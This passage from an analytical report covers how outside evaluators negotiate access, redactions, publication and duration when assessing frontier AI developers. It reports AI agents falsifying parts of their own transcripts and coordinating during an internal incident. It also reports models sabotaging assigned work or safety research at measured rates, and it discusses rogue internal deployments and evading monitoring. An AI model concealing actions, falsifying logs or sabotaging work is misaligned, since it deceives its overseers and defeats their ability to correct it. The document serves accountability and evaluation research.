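OpenAI's November agreements were narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had pledged two months earlier. The table compares them with Anthropic's, using the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Transluce's own description and press reports. It leaves out Goodfire, whose role is closer to contract work.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator may use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
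| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, almost as fully as the company's risk team | Anthropic may require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI, first phase | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | One reinforcement learning run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, first stage | Selected models, checkpoints and training data; monitoring systems; some researchers | Open conversation only with pre-approved staff |
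| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI decides on every request for more |

OpenAI says access should depend on what each evaluation needs. Assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, which can include source code and training data. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, described this as deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims under assessment. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally.

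There is a reasonable security argument for limiting evaluators to the access they need. Companies commonly restrict their own staff to the systems their jobs require, and an outsider with a narrow question may not need more. But someone has to decide what the evaluation needs before the evaluator has explored the systems, and under these terms OpenAI largely makes that decision.

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another. Von Arx also stressed that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If someone who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo Research's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may deter an employee with a complaint about the company's safety practices. Whether evaluators should have access to Slack is harder to judge, since it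 also holds a great deal of confidential material unrelated to any assessment. Access to only the channels about safety and incidents would address much of the criticism while exposing less of that material.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and one of three safety employees the company later fired. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak knows the subject well but is not a neutral source.

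The evaluators' own statements carry more weight because the evaluators have an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo Research described its engagement from the start as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, with "scoped rules of access". By 4 December, it was saying the limits were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

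OpenAI has therefore not yet delivered what Altman promised. Whether the narrower access is enough depends on the question. METR has a fair chance of learning how a model behaved in one training run from that run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. Apollo is in a worse position because one of its four claims, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, concerns everything the models did inside the company. If Meinke's description is right, Apollo might come across a counterexample, but it could not confirm the claim. Nightingale's researchers likewise warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

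### What deeper access costs the developer

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before granting more access. Even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets, since an evaluator can work out details of a model's size and architecture from its log-probabilities. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and inspect its filters learns how to defeat them, and the evaluator's notes would be valuable to an attacker. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies, as METR now does with Anthropic and OpenAI, might also pass on know-how without meaning to.

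Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think existing safeguards can probably control the risk. One safeguard is structured access, in which evaluators run certain grey-box and white-box analyses through an interface without holding the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The weights are the most important asset to protect because anyone who steals them has a working copy of the model, whereas a leaked document loses much of its value as the field moves on.

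When evaluators work on the developer's premises, sensitive material can stay there too, under stronger physical controls than a remote evaluation allows. But evaluators on site also see and overhear more. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work, restricting what they take away, and requiring a cooling-off period before they join a competitor.

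Demands on staff time are less dramatic but may cause more friction. If each member of a six-person evaluation team needs an hour a day from an engineer, the developer loses six hours daily, or most of one person's job. A large company can spare that time, but the evaluators need the engineers who understand the training run, and they are among the busiest staff before a launch. Standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would reduce the burden. However, a liaison can become a gatekeeper, so evaluators should be free to approach relevant staff directly.

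Charnock and colleagues also suggested in January that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks, partly because companies often undertake outside assessments that no law requires. But most of those assessments involved limited access and put little burden on the developer, so a company's willingness to host them is weak evidence that it would gain from a deeper one.

### Protecting both sides' secrets

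Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a test loses much of its value if the developer knows them. The questions may end up in the training data, by design or by accident, and the model's score will then partly reflect memory. In *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne use the term "mutual privacy" for the task of protecting both parties. They argue that current arrangements do this poorly and neglect the evaluator's side in particular.

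Even in an ordinary black-box test, the evaluator sends each question to the developer's servers. Embedding evaluators within the company can worsen this dependence on the developer's systems. METR's staff at Anthropic use company hardware, and Transluce's staff will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides.

To protect developers, Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record which files evaluators open. Such a record helps to trace a leak, but the developer can also use it to infer what the evaluator suspects. The parties could reduce this problem by giving the record to a security team not involved in the work under assessment, and letting that team open it only when it has reason to suspect misuse. Other safeguards are less problematic, such as accounts that expire automatically, secure file transfer and reading rooms for the most sensitive documents.

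Technical tools can protect both sides at once. In a secure enclave, an isolated area of a computer, the developer can load its model and the evaluator its questions without either seeing the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it ran an agreed calculation without revealing the private data it used. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient on large computations and less burdensome before evaluators can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

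For now, confidentiality depends heavily on how carefully people behave. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even in conversations where everyone knows the developer's identity. Only the researchers on an evaluation can generate or read the model's outputs, and they work in a separate private copy of METR's code. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns staff in its policy about revealing names in calendar entries and about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. Staff should not even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it does have access to.

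METR also logs slips and near misses, restricts most of its services to approved devices, and arranges security tests or audits at least once a year. Such a policy helps an evaluator negotiate access, because a developer that refuses access on security grounds then has to explain which risk remains.

### An access clause for the invented engagement

In place of black-box access to one near-final checkpoint, the evaluator might propose this:

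> The Developer will give six named members of the Evaluator's staff access to (a) the version of the Model intended for release and three earlier checkpoints, at least one from before the final stage of safety training; (b) the Model's full reasoning, without summary or editing, and a complete log of its actions; (c) the Developer's own tests for unauthorised action, their results, and reports of any such action during internal use; and (d) the employees responsible for training and monitoring the Model, whom the Evaluator may approach directly. In all other respects, the Evaluator will have the same access as the Developer's employees who assess this risk. The Developer may refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it will give in writing within one working day. The Evaluator may publish a list of refused requests, described in general terms. The Developer will not train any model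 on the Evaluator's test tasks or show them to staff who train models. The Evaluator will keep the Developer's confidential material on systems that the Developer has approved.

The clause leaves out gradients, fine-tuning and a helpful-only version. An evaluator could use white-box methods to study whether the model recognises a test, and with more time it should ask for the access they require. But six people with ten working days would make better use of their time by studying the logs and the reasoning. They would learn little from a helpful-only version about how the released model behaves unprompted.

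The one-day limit on refusals matters because the testing period is so short. A developer that took three days to answer a request would use up almost a third of that period, even without refusing the request.

An evaluator with access to more checkpoints must also decide how to divide its tasks among them. If it splits 300 tasks equally among four versions and finds no concealed action, the upper bound on the rate of concealed action in each version is about 4 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent if it had run all 300 on one version. It would do better to run 240 tasks on the release version, for a bound of about 1.25 per cent, and 20 on each earlier checkpoint. Finding no concealed action in 20 tasks proves very little, since the rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. But if an early checkpoint conceals an action in even one of them, the evaluator will know what to look for in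 the version that customers will use.

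## Who controls what may be published?

The evaluator in the hypothetical engagement has asked for access that would let it read the model's full reasoning and the developer's incident reports. The developer's draft would bar it from publishing anything about either without written approval. Disclosure terms matter more as access improves, because more of the report then depends on material that only the developer can release.

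Evaluators initially had little say over what they could publish. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under NDA, with neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies. By 2026 evaluators had negotiated much better terms, though these vary considerably between agreements.

### Four powers over a report

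A developer may have the power to check a draft for accuracy, redact certain information, approve publication, or edit the conclusions. People often call all four "review", although they have very different effects.

In an accuracy review, the developer points out mistakes in the draft and the evaluator decides what to change. This helps both sides, since the evaluator can correct errors, such as a misread log, before publication.

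A redaction right lets the developer remove agreed kinds of information from a report, and its effect depends on how the contract defines them. A right to remove personal data and trade secrets leaves most reports intact. For METR's November reports, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator learns that an outsider could not.

A developer with the power to approve publication can veto a report without changing its text, either by withholding consent or by taking months to reply. METR's earlier arrangements with companies required it to submit certain reports for approval. Under OpenAI's general terms for outside testers, the company approves publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, so it also makes the final decision on what counts as accurate.

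A developer with the power to edit conclusions can change what the evaluator is reported to have found. Anthropic had a mild form of this power over METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text for Anthropic's system card. Because METR could have refused to sign off, Anthropic could not publish a conclusion in METR's name that METR rejected. But readers can't tell which words, if any, Anthropic changed. METR explained the arrangement in a note at the top of its own copy so that readers could take it into account.

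Small differences in an agreement's wording can shift control over publication. If the developer has to approve each piece of evidence, the evidence stays out until someone agrees to include it, whereas if the developer has a right to redact within a fixed period, the evidence goes in unless someone objects. When the developer's legal department is too busy to respond, this default could determine what is published.

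OpenAI may "request" redactions from Transluce and Apollo Research. Transluce lists these requests as a restriction on its editorial control, even though the word ordinarily implies that one can refuse. Disputes about them can go up to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. A contract should specify who decides if the two sides still disagree.

### How a redaction statement works

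An evaluator can publish a redaction statement to disclose whether the developer removed material and whether the conclusions depend on what is missing. The evaluator has seen all the evidence, so it can judge how well what remains supports the conclusions. In November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

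If the evaluator states that nothing important is missing from the report, readers can check its reasoning against the evidence published there. If important evidence is missing, readers have to trust the evaluator on the conclusions that rest on it, without learning what that evidence showed.

A list of redactions is more useful than a general assurance. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online discussion: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of them affected METR's conclusions. A researcher interpreting the model's reasoning independently might still have wanted the longer extracts, but could at least tell from the list that they existed.

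How much readers learn about redactions depends on how important a redaction must be before the evaluator mentions it. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR noted a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. An evaluator can therefore state that no important information is missing even when a report has a fair number of redactions.

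In the invented engagement, suppose the developer removes a table and two transcripts. The evaluator could write, truthfully, that the developer had reviewed the report for confidentiality. Readers would learn much more from this:

> The Developer removed one table and two transcripts. The transcripts illustrate behaviour we describe in the text. Our estimate of how often the Model conceals its actions depends on the table, so readers cannot check the estimate.

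METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

### The *Frontier Risk Report* and silent exit

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI led to a public report of more than 300 pages in May 2026. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements (Neal & Leroy, 2026).

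METR first prepared a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies could redact or anonymise their own information "but had no editorial control", according to METR's announcement of the results. They also had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a courtesy draft, explicitly as a notice, one week before the planned publication date. It made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

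The main conclusion of METR's report was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust. All four companies remained in the pilot, which is some evidence that developers will tolerate bad news under these terms. But the conclusion was about the industry, and METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims. A company might be less tolerant of a report about itself alone.

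The terms also let a company withdraw for any reason, without METR announcing it, at any point before the company approved the use of any of its non-public information. METR prepared the private reports before that approval, so a company could apparently read what METR had concluded about it and then leave. A company that withdrew could not block the report on the companies that stayed.

METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that it offered the silent exit partly because it needed good working relationships with companies. Four companies finished the pilot, but readers cannot tell from the list of participants whether a fifth started it.

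A silent exit can hide a lot of information, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 companies start such assessments and 30 have a serious safety gap. Fifteen of those 30 leave silently, as do 7 of the other 70.

| | Serious gap | No serious gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the assessment | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Leave silently | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Stay until publication | 15 | 63 | 78 |

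Before reading any findings, someone who sees that a company has stayed can put the chance of a serious gap at 15/78, or 19 per cent. If the evaluator disclosed the exits, the chance for a company that left would be 15/22, or 68 per cent, more than double the initial estimate of 30 per cent.

When exits are silent, readers can't distinguish companies that left from those that never took part. Suppose 22 companies left, 15 of which have a gap, and another 100 never took part, 30 of which have a gap. Then 45 of the 122 companies without a report have a gap, or 37 per cent. The absence of a report is therefore only slightly worrying, although it ought to be alarming for the 22 companies that left.

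Disclosure would also change who takes part. Suppose public exits would deter 15 of the 30 companies with gaps from starting, while everyone else joins and stays. Published reports would then cover 15 companies with gaps and 70 without, so the chance of a gap would be 15/85, or 18 per cent, barely lower than 19 per cent. The 15 deterred companies would also miss the private report that might have alerted them to the problem.

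This is the best argument for silent exit in a first pilot, when an evaluator mostly needs companies to try the process. It gets weaker as assessments become routine and refusing one attracts attention. An evaluator could also publish the name of every company it invited, so that declining no longer protects a company from questions. In the last example, only 15 companies would have refused, and all of them would have had a gap.

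### The November redactions at Anthropic

For its November assessment, METR interviewed Anthropic employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Brinsa describes the estimate as the judgment of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so anyone who wants to check it especially needs the underlying evidence.

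Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did so because the confidential details could help other developers move faster.

METR's report includes a table that separates the important evidence METR could discuss from the important evidence it could not. Together, the table and descriptions elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. The table is more useful than a bare redaction statement because readers can see which parts of the argument they have to take on trust.

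Anthropic's reason is plausible. A rival would learn a lot from evidence of how AI speeds up a company's research, and publishing something close to a recipe would work against Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow its progress. The redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial position as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Investors, like everyone else, would have to rely on METR's summary. An outsider can't tell from the stated reason how much each consideration mattered.

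There is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its right merely to avoid embarrassment. METR was able to publish that Anthropic's private estimate of its speedup was closer to a factor of two than its public wording suggested, and to criticise that wording. A developer trying to remove unfavourable facts would probably have removed this first.

The same redaction right applied to METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, which came out on the same day. METR said it had described all the redactions important to its conclusions, and gave no similar warning that most of the best evidence was missing. A broad redaction clause may remove little useful information from a review of an argument that is already largely public, but a great deal from an investigation of how a company does its research. An evaluator that plans to study research methods should negotiate over examples of the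 evidence it expects to use.

It could also ask for redactions to expire, since evidence that was too sensitive to publish in November may be harmless a year later. Other researchers could then check METR's interpretation of that evidence, although too late to affect decisions about the models concerned.

### Apollo's terms and the attestation rule

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. One will cover whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and whether subversive reasoning can be detected. Each will describe the methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo could not assess.

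Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is useful but hard to enforce, since the most damaging evidence will often be confidential too. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions. Reporting both effects helps because an evaluator might be entirely confident of a finding that nobody else can check.

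Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI's employees unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it has established the fact independently and no longer needs OpenAI's attestation to publish it. If it has no such records, it can ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that it asked for an attestation and didn't get one, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

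There are good reasons for such a rule. The engineer may have misremembered, or may know about only one of several monitors. Staff may also speak more freely if they know a casual remark won't appear in a report under the company's name. An attestation also gives the public an official answer for which the company is responsible.

This arrangement is weak because the company decides whether to confirm facts that may count against it. Narrow access makes this worse, because an evaluator that can't look at the records depends on the attestation. A request may also reveal the source. If only two engineers on the list of approved contacts work on monitoring, their managers can easily guess which of them mentioned the gap. An evaluator can reduce this risk by asking about a system's whole history instead of the particular week.

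Readers learn more from a refusal when Apollo can describe precisely what it asked. "OpenAI declined one attestation" would be almost useless to them, but "OpenAI declined to confirm whether its monitors ran continuously during the period we assessed" would show them which conclusion to doubt. The published summary of the terms does not make clear which of these Apollo could write.

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". It used that right in early December, when it complained publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called the claim a mischaracterisation. Without meta-transparency, the public might not have heard about the dispute until the final reports, if then. But readers still have to choose between two accounts of a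 contract, and they could judge better if the parties published the clause that defines the scope.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Publication terms bind the developer and the evaluator, but employees who talk to the evaluator may bear most of the personal risk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 1 October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the newspaper's report that the company accused them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

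OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with the three researchers after an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) gives the same reason. The company called the matter a breach of trust and denied that it was related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details of what they had done.

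The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Korbak wrote that the reason he was given for his firing was the way he had communicated with METR, and that he received no further details. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job.

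Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor advanced AI systems. In their letter, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

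The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have had proof of a serious breach that it could not describe without disclosing more confidential information. Or the researchers may have shared what they thought their work required, under rules that left room for disagreement. Only Korbak's account directly connects a dismissal to METR, so the three cases may not all have concerned the same conversations.

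Whatever happened, other employees now have a reason to be cautious with evaluators. An agreement can reduce that caution if the developer tells its staff in writing what they may share and whom to ask when unsure. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. If someone in that role can end up in a dispute about how to talk to them, the term "access to relevant staff" is too vague. Clear written permission would also help a developer enforce its rules fairly against someone who did leak.

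### How much should stay confidential?

Some information should stay private even if the evaluator and the developer trust each other completely. This includes instructions for defeating a safeguard and customers' personal data. It also includes faster training methods, which could help competitors build more capable models before anyone knows how to make them safe. Security researchers commonly give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it, and AI evaluators can do the same.

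Confidentiality can also improve the evidence. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report because it could promise not to publish all of it. If every document an evaluator read might become public, a developer would have a reason to share less, and its staff might write internal reports more cautiously. Evaluators can reasonably keep some of their own affairs private too. The policy in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) covers METR's relationships with AI companies, policy work and funding, as well as unreleased models. But readers need to know about an evaluator's ties to a developer to judge its independence, so an evaluator should disclose the important ones.

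The case for publication is that it gives the public a source of information other than the developers. As Chan and Huamani point out, AI companies have provided most of the available details about the technology and its risks, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety. A private assessment may help a developer fix a problem, but outsiders don't learn how large the problem was or whether the developer fixed it. Apollo Research argues that public assessments of how companies develop frontier AI are urgently needed.

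Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of disclosure: no information, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, including the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and indicate which redactions matter. They also want the developer to respond publicly, explaining which recommendations it will adopt and how.

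The developer's reasons for secrecy mostly apply to particular evidence. They rarely justify hiding that an assessment took place, that it ended early, or that the evaluator reached an unfavourable conclusion. An agreement can guarantee the evaluator's right to publish those facts and leave the parties to negotiate over the evidence. Sometimes even the conclusion could help an attacker, for example if an evaluator finds that anyone can bypass a safeguard with a few simple words. A short delay while the developer repairs the safeguard would deal with most such cases.

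Giving the full findings to an independent board committee, as Transluce will do at OpenAI, is a sensible addition when the public version has large gaps. The committee can check whether the redacted material should affect the company's decisions. But its members answer to the organisation they oversee, so this does little to help customers or governments make their own decisions.

### A disclosure clause for the invented engagement

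In place of the developer's veto over publication, the evaluator might offer this:

> The Evaluator will publish a report of its findings and send the Developer a draft five working days before publication. The Developer may point out errors, but the Evaluator will decide the wording and the conclusions. Within those five days, the Developer may redact only (a) trade secrets about how it built the Model, (b) details that would help someone defeat a safeguard, and (c) personal data, and it will give a specific reason for each redaction. It may not redact a conclusion because it is unfavourable, or prevent the Evaluator from describing the terms of this agreement. Redactions under (b) will end when the Developer has repaired the weakness or after 90 days, whichever is sooner. The Evaluator will publish a general description of each redaction and state whether its conclusions depend on the missing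 material. If either party ends the engagement early, the other may disclose this. The Evaluator may publish information from an employee if it finds independent evidence or the Developer confirms it. The Developer will answer a request for confirmation within two working days, and if it refuses, the Evaluator may publish the question and the refusal. The Developer will tell its employees in writing what they may discuss with the Evaluator, and will not penalise anyone for a discussion within those limits.

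The five-day review fits into the last week before release, so the report can appear on release day. The developer can't delay publication by failing to reply.

The developer will probably object to a 90-day limit on delaying publication. A company can often fix an ordinary software bug in that time, but it may have to retrain a model to remove a weakness, and even then some version of the weakness may remain. The evaluator could agree to withhold the exact method for longer, provided it may publish the existence and severity of the problem after 90 days.

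The sentence about early endings may be harder to negotiate. A developer could reasonably worry that readers will assume the worst when an engagement ended because of scheduling or a disagreement about security. The evaluator can offer to publish the developer's explanation alongside its own. But it should keep the right to disclose the exit, because in the earlier example, learning only that a company had left would raise readers' estimate of a serious gap from 30 to 68 per cent.

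## When does an evaluation stop, pause or move up to someone else?

The developer in the invented engagement wants the work to end on release day, whatever the tests have found. An evaluation can also end because the evaluator has finished the planned tests or gathered enough evidence to meet an agreed standard, because a safety event forces a halt, or because one party withdraws. If the agreement mentions only a date, the parties will have to argue about the other cases as they arise, probably in the last days before a launch.

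| How the evaluation ends | Who should be able to trigger it | What the parties should settle first |
|---|---|---|
| The time runs out | Neither party, though the evaluator may claim a limited extension | How to report unfinished questions |
| The planned tests are complete | The evaluator | Whether "complete" includes the analysis |
| The evidence reaches an agreed strength | The evaluator | The threshold, and a maximum length |
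| A safety event forces a halt | Either party, at once | Who may restart the tests, and what happens to the lost time |
| One party withdraws | Either party | The latest date for leaving, and what the other may publish |

The developer should not decide when the evidence is strong enough, because it could end the evaluation after a run of good results. The evaluator has a milder temptation to keep going, since there is always another test worth running. A maximum length for the evaluation is therefore reasonable.

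When a model reaches a real system, as happened at UK AISI and Irregular, whoever notices has to be able to stop the test without asking permission. Security testers commonly agree on such emergency stops in advance. Restarting can wait until both sides are satisfied. But a developer that disliked where the tests were heading could halt them over something trivial and keep them stopped until the release date, so the evaluator should get the lost days back.

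### Fixed, flexible and continuous assessments

Charnock and colleagues compare three ways to set the length of an embedded assessment. With a fixed period, the developer can plan staff time, supervision and workspace, and the evaluator can plan its other work. But the parties have to choose the period before the evaluator understands the systems, so they may well guess wrong. A hard deadline also discourages the evaluator from following up unexpected findings near the end.

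A flexible assessment runs until the evaluator has met criteria set at the start, such as answering each question to an agreed level of confidence. This leaves time to debug and rerun tests, but costs are harder to predict, and the parties may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. Charnock and colleagues suggest either a maximum length or a rule that both parties must agree to any extension. The maximum is the better safeguard, because under the other rule a developer can end an awkward inquiry by refusing to extend it.

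In a continuous assessment, evaluators stay indefinitely. US regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and station examiners permanently at the largest banks. Evaluators who stay can look into an incident without negotiating a new contract, and can check that a repair still works after the systems change. Continuous assessment requires permanent staff on both sides, and evaluators may grow too close to the people they assess. To reduce that risk, staff from the evaluator's own organisation who work elsewhere could periodically review the findings.

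Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment now, with flexible reviews as a stopgap. That makes sense for internal systems that change constantly. But the inspectors they describe work for regulators that a bank or power plant can't turn away, whereas an AI developer's evaluators are there by invitation. Continuous assessment also has no natural point at which anyone must reach a conclusion, which is a good reason for the quarterly reports they recommend. For a test before a release, a fixed period with a limited right to extend it seems more practical.

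Some events should reopen a finished evaluation. UK AISI lists major model updates, new tools such as web search, and outside advances that help users get more from a model. Evaluators can see many of these themselves, but they depend on the developer to tell them about changes to its internal monitoring or its agents' permissions.

### Two days that became six

METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI shows how much an extension can matter. On 29 July 2026 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the Hugging Face attack, including how the agents had reasoned and whether they had collaborated or concealed their actions. They left out how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Three investigators planned to spend two days on site.

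METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigators started with about 80 selected transcripts of agents' runs and asked for more. OpenAI supplied about 200 more and, late on the final day, the full contents of a message board that the agents had used to coordinate. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. They then reported that their transcripts seemed to cover only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days.

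To measure what was missing, the investigators sampled messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated this on a larger sample after the second visit and found that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity. By the end of the third visit, with about 1,300 transcripts, METR estimated the figure at a bit over 90 per cent. The investigators did not learn until that visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, for instance by running a different command from the one shown. They found this in about 7 per cent of transcripts, always on a small scale. A report written after two days would have given a much weaker answer to the question about concealment.

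Other evaluators could use the same sampling method to decide when to stop. The parties might agree, for example, that an investigation continues until the evaluator has at least 90 per cent of the relevant records, up to a maximum number of days.

The investigators also needed a large computing budget. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents did much of the reading, which used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. Between the first and third visits, OpenAI also raised the number of tokens they could process per minute tenfold. Without the credits and higher limits, they could have analysed far less in six days.

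Even with more time, the investigators could not have used the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal research prototype not intended for release, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant that the investigators had only records of what it had done and could not test it further. An agreement that allows an emergency halt should therefore require the developer to preserve the model and its logs, and should set conditions for using them later.

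OpenAI deserves credit for granting the extensions, but the investigators had no right to them. No launch depended on that prototype, so OpenAI probably found it easier to grant more time than a developer would two weeks before a release. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had influenced judgment calls in drafting and editing. An evaluator with a right to more time would be less indebted to the developer.

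### What 300 runs can show

Suppose a model conceals an unauthorised action once in every 1,000 runs. The chance that an evaluator sees at least one case in *n* runs is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in one run in 1,000, an evaluator has a 26 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 300 runs and a 95 per cent chance in 3,000.

The 3/*n* rule of thumb, for runs that produce no case, comes from a similar equation. It gives the rate *p* at which the chance of seeing nothing in 300 runs falls to 5 per cent:

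(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is just under 1 per cent, close to 3/300, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence, so the evaluator can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 200.

Low rates like these do occur. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, sabotaged its assigned work 0.8 per cent of the time. At that rate, an evaluator would have a 91 per cent chance of seeing sabotage at least once in 300 runs, but only a 55 per cent chance in 100.

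The time needed to check runs can limit their number more than the time needed to produce them. If someone in the invented engagement needs 20 minutes to check each run, 300 runs take 100 hours and 3,000 take 1,000 hours. Six people working eight-hour days have 480 hours in ten days. For 3,000 runs, they would have to leave most of the checking to AI models, which would probably miss some cases. If checking misses half the concealed actions, the upper bound on the rate of concealed actions from 300 clean runs doubles to about 2 per cent.

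These calculations assume that the runs are independent and representative. If the evaluator runs each of 30 tasks ten times, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on the task, the 300 runs amount to something closer to 30 independent observations. The upper bound is then nearer 10 per cent.

Runs are representative if they resemble the situations the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. In a three-day test of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, UK AISI found no instance of the model sabotaging safety research. In UK AISI's later tests of whether models would continue sabotage attempts, Opus 4.6 actively did so in 3 per cent of cases. If a model sabotages research 3 per cent of the time, 100 runs have a 95 per cent chance of showing it at least once, so the difference between the two results is probably due more to the different situations than to the number of runs. A clean result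 in one kind of test is therefore weak evidence about how the model would behave in another.

One remedy is to draw test cases at random from real use. Anthropic reran 9,000 randomly chosen requests that its staff had made to Claude Code, its coding tool, and flagged no sabotage by Opus 4.6. If the checks were reliable, this supports an upper bound of about 1 in 3,000 on the rate of sabotage for requests of that kind. This method would still miss a model that commits sabotage only on rare occasions when it is confident of escaping detection. UK AISI raised that possibility about its own tests.

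The parties should also agree on what happens after a positive result. An evaluator that stops at the first concealed action and calculates the rate from the runs so far, such as 1 in 40, will on average overstate the true rate. The evaluator should finish the planned runs and investigate the case separately.

### When the honest answer is "no conclusion"

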